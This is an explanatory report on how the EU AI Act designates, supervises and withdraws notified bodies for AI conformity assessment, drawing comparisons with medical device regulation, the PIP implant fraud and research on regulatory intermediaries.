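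A revision of the Medical Devices Regulation could add the missing procedure. When BSI wrote its paper, the debate about simplifying that regulation had led to a much more far-reaching proposal to move the product laws from Section A to Section B, where the AI Act's rules on notified bodies do not apply directly. BSI opposed the move. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms that the legislators kept medical devices in Section A. Unless the revision creates a single application, medical device certifiers will have to apply separately under the AI Act, although they can reuse their documents.

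BSI also wanted the authorities to treat AI Act designation as an extension of an existing body's scope, and to examine only its AI skills. It makes sense not to examine matters such as impartiality again, since that would add little. But calling the designation an extension would save little work by itself, because extensions under the AI Act follow the same procedures as first applications. Most of the saving has to come from how the authority uses evidence from earlier assessments.

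A certifier designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Under Article 28(8), its AI designation applies to all the Section A laws under which it is designated. Read literally, this might allow a certifier that has shown it can assess AI in lifts to also assess AI in medical devices, if it already certifies both products. However, Annex XIV limits a certifier to the types of AI in its designation. A single application that lists every AIP code and includes evidence for each is therefore safer.

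### Assessing AI before designation

Existing product certifiers that do not yet have an AI Act designation may assess AI under Article 43(3) only if, when notifying them under the product law, the authorities checked that they were independent, free of conflicts of interest, professionally competent and sufficiently staffed.

The staffing condition refers to Article 31(11), which includes experience of AI. BSI points out that the authorities assessed medical device bodies for their knowledge of medical devices, before the AI Act existed. Few of these bodies would meet the condition on a strict reading, while a lenient reading would let them assess AI although nobody had checked that they understood it. Article 43(3) accepts the assessment behind the existing notification as evidence, which favours the lenient reading but weakens the safeguard.

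It is also unclear how long the power lasts. Recital 18 describes a power to assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would end in late January 2028, about six months before the requirements for AI in products apply on 2 August 2028, so certifiers could use it only for early assessments, before manufacturers had to comply. Article 43(3), however, gives the power no expiry date. 28 January 2028 is only the deadline for applying, and a certifier that applied in time could apparently continue while the authority considered its application.

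The article should prevail, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override the provision it explains. However, Annex XIV, which is also binding, allows only bodies designated under the AI Act to carry out assessments. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to treat Article 43(3) as a specific exception to that general rule. Even then, the article leaves open what happens to a body that misses the deadline or whose application fails. BSI had asked the legislators to specify what bodies could do during the 18 months, but the final text does not list the permitted activities.

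### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

When the European Commission proposed the amendment, it listed delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems threatening the Act's application. Team-NB was more pessimistic in its comments on the legislators' agreement. It argued that almost two years had gone largely unused, and that designation could begin only after the Union and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the medical devices. Team-NB expected bottlenecks as the deadline approached, partly because late standards make assessments more complex.

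Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, an October 2025 letter to the Commission, proposes using the existing designations and asks for compensation for extra costs. Both easier designation and compensation would benefit Team-NB's members financially. But the letter also describes a problem that new designations would not solve: manufacturers submit incomplete files, which take up specialists' time in further rounds of review.

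The designation of medical device certifiers supports the concern about time. Certifiers could apply under the Medical Devices Regulation from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, about 14 months later. About 20 had been designated when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and about 50 by 2025. If the designation process under the AI Act started in early 2027 and took equally long to produce a first designation, that designation would come in spring 2028, only a few months before the product requirements apply.

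AI designation could be faster because many applicants will already have passed most of the general tests and the AI Act, unlike medical device law, does not require joint assessments by several countries. Part of Team-NB's timetable may also be too cautious. The codes have been in force since July 2026, and recital 18 confirms that certifiers can apply at any time. The main obstacles now are that some states have no authority or too few specialists.

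How badly a bottleneck would affect products depends heavily on the transitional rule. If the power in Article 43(3) continues after January 2028, a medical device body can assess AI while its application is pending, so slow authorities need not keep devices off the market. If the power expires, every delay in designation leaves fewer assessors available. The Commission could remove much of this risk by stating which interpretation it will accept.

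Notified bodies for biometrics could run short sooner than those for products. The requirements for biometrics apply eight months earlier, and no existing notified bodies have a transitional power in this area. A few bodies might be enough if harmonised standards are ready, since providers that apply the standards in full can assess their own systems.

Team-NB's timetable implies that medical device certifiers had no AI Act designations when it commented on the agreement in 2026. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the Act, with their identification numbers and the activities that each may carry out. The activities matter more to manufacturers than the number of bodies, because bodies with codes only for medical images would not help a company whose product uses generative AI.

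## Supervising notified bodies and withdrawing their designation

The AI Act calls for "regular" monitoring of notified bodies but sets no interval. If the national accreditation body does the monitoring, the international standard ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to visit each notified body at least every two years and fully reassess each one at least every five. An authority that does the monitoring itself has to set its own interval.

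### What the authority can see

Article 34(3), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires a notified body to hand over all relevant documentation on request, including its clients' documents. An authority can therefore pick a few certificates for face recognition systems and compare the provider's technical documentation with the notified body's reports on it. If the provider tested its system only on portraits taken in good light, and the notified body accepted the results for use in railway stations, the authority should be able to see that from the files.

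The article covers only documents and does not mention access to the AI system or a right to observe the notified body's staff at work. An authority that wants either will probably need a basis in national law or a condition in the designation.

*Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires a notified body to tell the notifying authority, without being asked, which certificates it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also report requests for information from market surveillance authorities, which can be an early sign that a certified system has caused trouble. If a notified body never refuses a certificate, the authority has to read its files to find out whether it is lenient or its clients are well prepared.

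Article 33 extends this supervision to subcontractors and subsidiaries. The notified body must ensure that they meet the same requirements it does, and must tell the authority that it uses them. It must keep documents on their qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontract ends. The body has to publish a list of its subsidiaries but not of its subcontractors, so if it sends all its bias testing to one outside laboratory, the authority may be the only outsider able to notice.

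### Restriction, suspension and withdrawal

An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, or neglects its obligations, must investigate without delay. It must tell the body what the objections are and hear its reply. If the doubts prove justified, Article 36 requires the authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

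If a certifier's only expert on generative AI resigns, the authority could restrict the designation to other types of system until the certifier finds a replacement. Suspension would suit a certifier whose test procedures are unsound but fixable, and withdrawal would suit one that has issued certificates without doing the tests.

After a notified body's designation is suspended or restricted, its certificates remain valid if the notifying authority confirms within one month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets out a timetable for fixing the problems. They also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime and can still oversee the existing ones. If the body can't oversee them, each provider has three months to confirm in writing that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

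Withdrawal is harsher because another notified body must always take over. These rules don't protect certificates that the original body should never have issued. The authority must order that body to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable period set by the authority.

Most EU product laws say little about certificates. *Article 45 Changes to notifications* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), from the Cyber Resilience Act, follows the 2008 template in providing the same three sanctions as the AI Act and covering the notified body's files. The AI Act's longer rules closely follow Article 46 of the Medical Devices Regulation.

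### A withdrawal, date by date

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a remote biometric identification system with a certificate that a German notified body properly issued. On 1 March 2029, the German authority withdraws the body's designation and informs the Commission and the other member states.

| Date | What the law requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2029 | The notified body must have told the company about the withdrawal (10 days) |
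| 1 June 2029 | The German authority must have reported on how the withdrawal affects the body's certificates (three months) |
| 1 December 2029 | Provisional validity ends, unless the French authority extends it (nine months) |
| 1 March 2030 | The new notified body must have completed its assessment (12 months); on a strict reading, extensions also end here |
| 1 December 2030 | Extensions end on a generous reading (21 months) |

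The certificate stays valid for the nine months only if a French authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body confirms in writing that it takes immediate responsibility for the system and will assess it within 12 months. Article 36 sets no deadline for either confirmation, so the certificate's status is uncertain until both have arrived. The company may also lose the first 10 days because nobody has told it about the withdrawal yet.

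France can extend the certificate by three months at a time, for periods "which shall not exceed 12 months in total". That limit could cover the extensions alone, which would allow four of them after the first nine months. It could also cover the certificate's whole provisional life, which would allow only one, ending on the day the new assessment is due. The grammar supports the first reading, since "which" follows "additional periods". The second fits the assessment deadline better and gives the new body no reason to delay. A cautious provider should plan for the certificate to last only 12 months.

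Article 36 is also written for providers with a registered place of business in a member state. It does not specify which authority should confirm that the system is safe when the provider is, for example, a company in California.

If no other notified body is designated for the same kind of system, none can take over, so the second condition is not met and the certificate loses its provisional validity. Another notified body could apply to extend the scope of its designation, but its national authority would have no deadline for deciding. The company would have to stop selling the system in the meantime, unless harmonised standards exist and it can switch to internal control by applying them in full.

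Even a suitable notified body may decline to take over certificates, because it would have to accept responsibility for a system it has never examined, relying on the work of a competitor that has lost its designation. An authority that knows this has a reason to suspend a designation when it should withdraw it, since certificates can stay valid during a suspension without a second body. Notified bodies for AI will therefore be hard to remove while there are few of them.

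A notified body that plans to close voluntarily must give a year's notice. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes if another body takes them over. The new body must finish its full assessment within those nine months.

### The breast implants that passed every audit

A medical device case shows what can go wrong when a certifier does no more than the rules require. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

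The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had been PIP's notified body since 1997. It examined the design file and audited the quality management system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, whom a French court convicted of fraud in 2013, admitted telling his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

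Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that national law decides whether a patient can claim damages from a notified body.

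National courts have reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but ruled in a health insurer's case in 2020 that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable again in 2021.

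An authority that had only read TÜV Rheinland's files would probably have found them in order, because the deception took place in the factory. The AI equivalent would be a provider that submits one model for assessment and sells another, or removes the difficult cases from its test data. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits of the provider and allows the notified body to retest certified systems during those audits. It does not require unannounced visits, which the Medical Devices Regulation made a standing duty after the scandal.

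### Joint assessments of medical device certifiers

The scandal also changed how authorities supervise notified bodies. National authorities had previously assessed medical device notified bodies alone. From 2013, experts from the Commission and from other countries' authorities joined these assessments, looked at the same evidence and could disagree with the national authority. Early joint assessments found superficial reviews of clinical data and too few properly qualified staff.

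The number of notified bodies certifying medical devices in the EU fell from roughly 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. Joint assessments probably explain much of the fall, although some bodies merged and others left voluntarily when the rules became stricter. Some bodies that stayed lost the right to assess certain high-risk devices, which the totals don't show.

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made the system permanent. A joint team, normally of three experts, takes part in assessing each applicant and in later full reassessments. The table compares the regulation's rules with those of the AI Act.

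| | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | National authority with a joint team | National authority or accreditation body |
| Routine checks | At least once a year, with an on-site audit | "Regular" |
| Watching assessors at work | Required | Not mentioned |
| Full reassessment | At fixed intervals, with a joint team | Not mentioned |
| Checks between authorities | Peer review | Exchange of knowledge and best practices |
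| Commission's power to withdraw a designation | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's legislators therefore copied the medical device rules on what happens to certificates after a notified body fails, and left out most of the rules that help authorities detect a failure. They had a reason to keep the procedure simple, since joint teams take time to assemble and medical device designations were notoriously slow. But an authority with one or two AI specialists would benefit more from visiting experts than a well-staffed medical regulator does.

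Joint assessments have not made notified bodies for medical devices uniform. In May 2026 the Commission published a regulation on how these bodies must organise their work. Its recitals mention "inconsistent and divergent interpretations", according to *Europe Legislates More Formal Processes and Timelines Related to Notified Bodies* (Crawford and Loh, 2026). The Commission also wants to relax some controls. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that its December 2025 proposal for medical devices would have notified bodies audit manufacturers only once every two years and let them replace on-site audits with remote ones. Remote audits would have made it even easier for PIP to deceive its auditors.

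### What the Commission and other states can do

After the objection period ends, other member states have no formal way under the AI Act to challenge a notified body, but they can report their doubts to the Commission.

Under Article 37, the Commission must investigate, where necessary, all cases in which there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. The notifying authority must supply relevant information on request. If the doubts are justified, the Commission asks the member state to correct the problem. The EU's 2008 template for product legislation gives the Commission no further powers, but under the AI Act it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself if the state fails to act. It must first submit its draft decision to a committee of member state representatives, which can block it by a qualified majority.

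This gives the Commission leverage over an authority that refuses to act. It is less useful when the authority hasn't noticed a problem, because someone has to supply the reasons for doubt. A competitor or an injured user might do so, but neither can read the notified body's files.

Article 38 requires the Commission to organise a group of notified bodies and an exchange of knowledge between notifying authorities. Authorities could use the exchange to compare how they would judge the same sample file, which would expose differences early. The article doesn't require them to do this, or to change anything if their judgements differ.

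### Paid by the companies they assess

Political scientists call organisations such as notified bodies "regulatory intermediaries". *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes how a regulator works through a third party to influence the companies it wants to regulate. The regulator gains expertise and reach, but those companies may capture the intermediary just as they may capture the regulator. In the EU system, this risk arises at two levels, because a state may also be protective of a certifier that brings business into the country.

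There is good experimental evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the plants in the study. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

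Pollution readings are easier to repeat than AI assessments, and European certifiers have larger reputations to lose than small auditing firms in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of payment. Still, a notifying authority could adopt the repeat measurements without changing who pays the certifiers. It could ask an independent laboratory to redo the tests behind a few certificates each year, if it found the money and the provider gave access to the system.

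Article 31 of the AI Act is weaker than the 2008 template on assessors' pay. It omits the template's ban on tying pay to results and imposes only a general duty to safeguard impartiality. A careful authority would still ask whether assessors' bonuses depend on results.

Competition across borders makes the problem worse, because a provider can hire any notified body in the Union. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant with the design of one that its manufacturer had recalled. Cohen reported in *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012) that they found a notified body willing to approve it.

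According to the technology industry association Orgalim's *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026), the EU lacked a coherent, enforceable accreditation system before 2008. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other, which gives an accredited certifier's home state less room to be lenient. But these evaluations examine the accreditation body and only a sample of its work on certifiers. They also don't cover notified bodies without an accreditation certificate, which under the AI Act may include many established medical device certifiers.

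Liability should also deter carelessness, but it is slow and uncertain. In the PIP litigation, French courts were still ruling on the certifier's role 11 years after the fraud was discovered. A person whom an AI system wrongly rejects or misidentifies may never learn that a notified body was involved.

A provider must declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must inform each other of approvals they have refused or withdrawn. These rules make it harder for a provider refused in one country to quietly try again in another, but they do not stop a provider from applying to the most lenient body first.

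### The planned revision of the common rules

The Commission could address some of these weaknesses when it revises the New Legislative Framework. Its announcement of the revision, reproduced in *EUs regelverk for varer* on the Norwegian site Europalov, includes "updating the rules on notified conformity assessment bodies". *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists these bodies among the three main themes of a public consultation that ended in February 2026.

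By September, when the press saw a draft, the public debate was mostly about imports. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to release it on 6 October. The draft also provided for centralised enforcement and made online marketplaces liable, according to *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (Euronews, 2026).

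On 5 October the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband was still calling for the reform to go further. It wants the Commission to turn its idea of a European market surveillance agency into an "EU Product Compliance Agency" with a wider remit, because supervision and enforcement still differ considerably between countries. The association's members, including TÜV Rheinland, would gain if lenient authorities elsewhere had to become stricter, but the complaint may still be right.

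Two days later, EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the Commission had proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, one of the three parts of the planned package. The article does not mention new rules for notifying authorities. The Commission expects its proposal to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, but this would come too late for the AI requirements that apply from December 2027.

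A more direct reform would make accreditation compulsory for notified bodies, with few exceptions. AI certifiers would then come under an accreditor that its foreign peers evaluate, and ministries with little technical knowledge could no longer approve applicants on their own. Established certifiers without accreditation would have to get it, which could delay them when manufacturers need them most. If the revised framework remains a template, it will not change the AI Act until legislators amend the Act as well.
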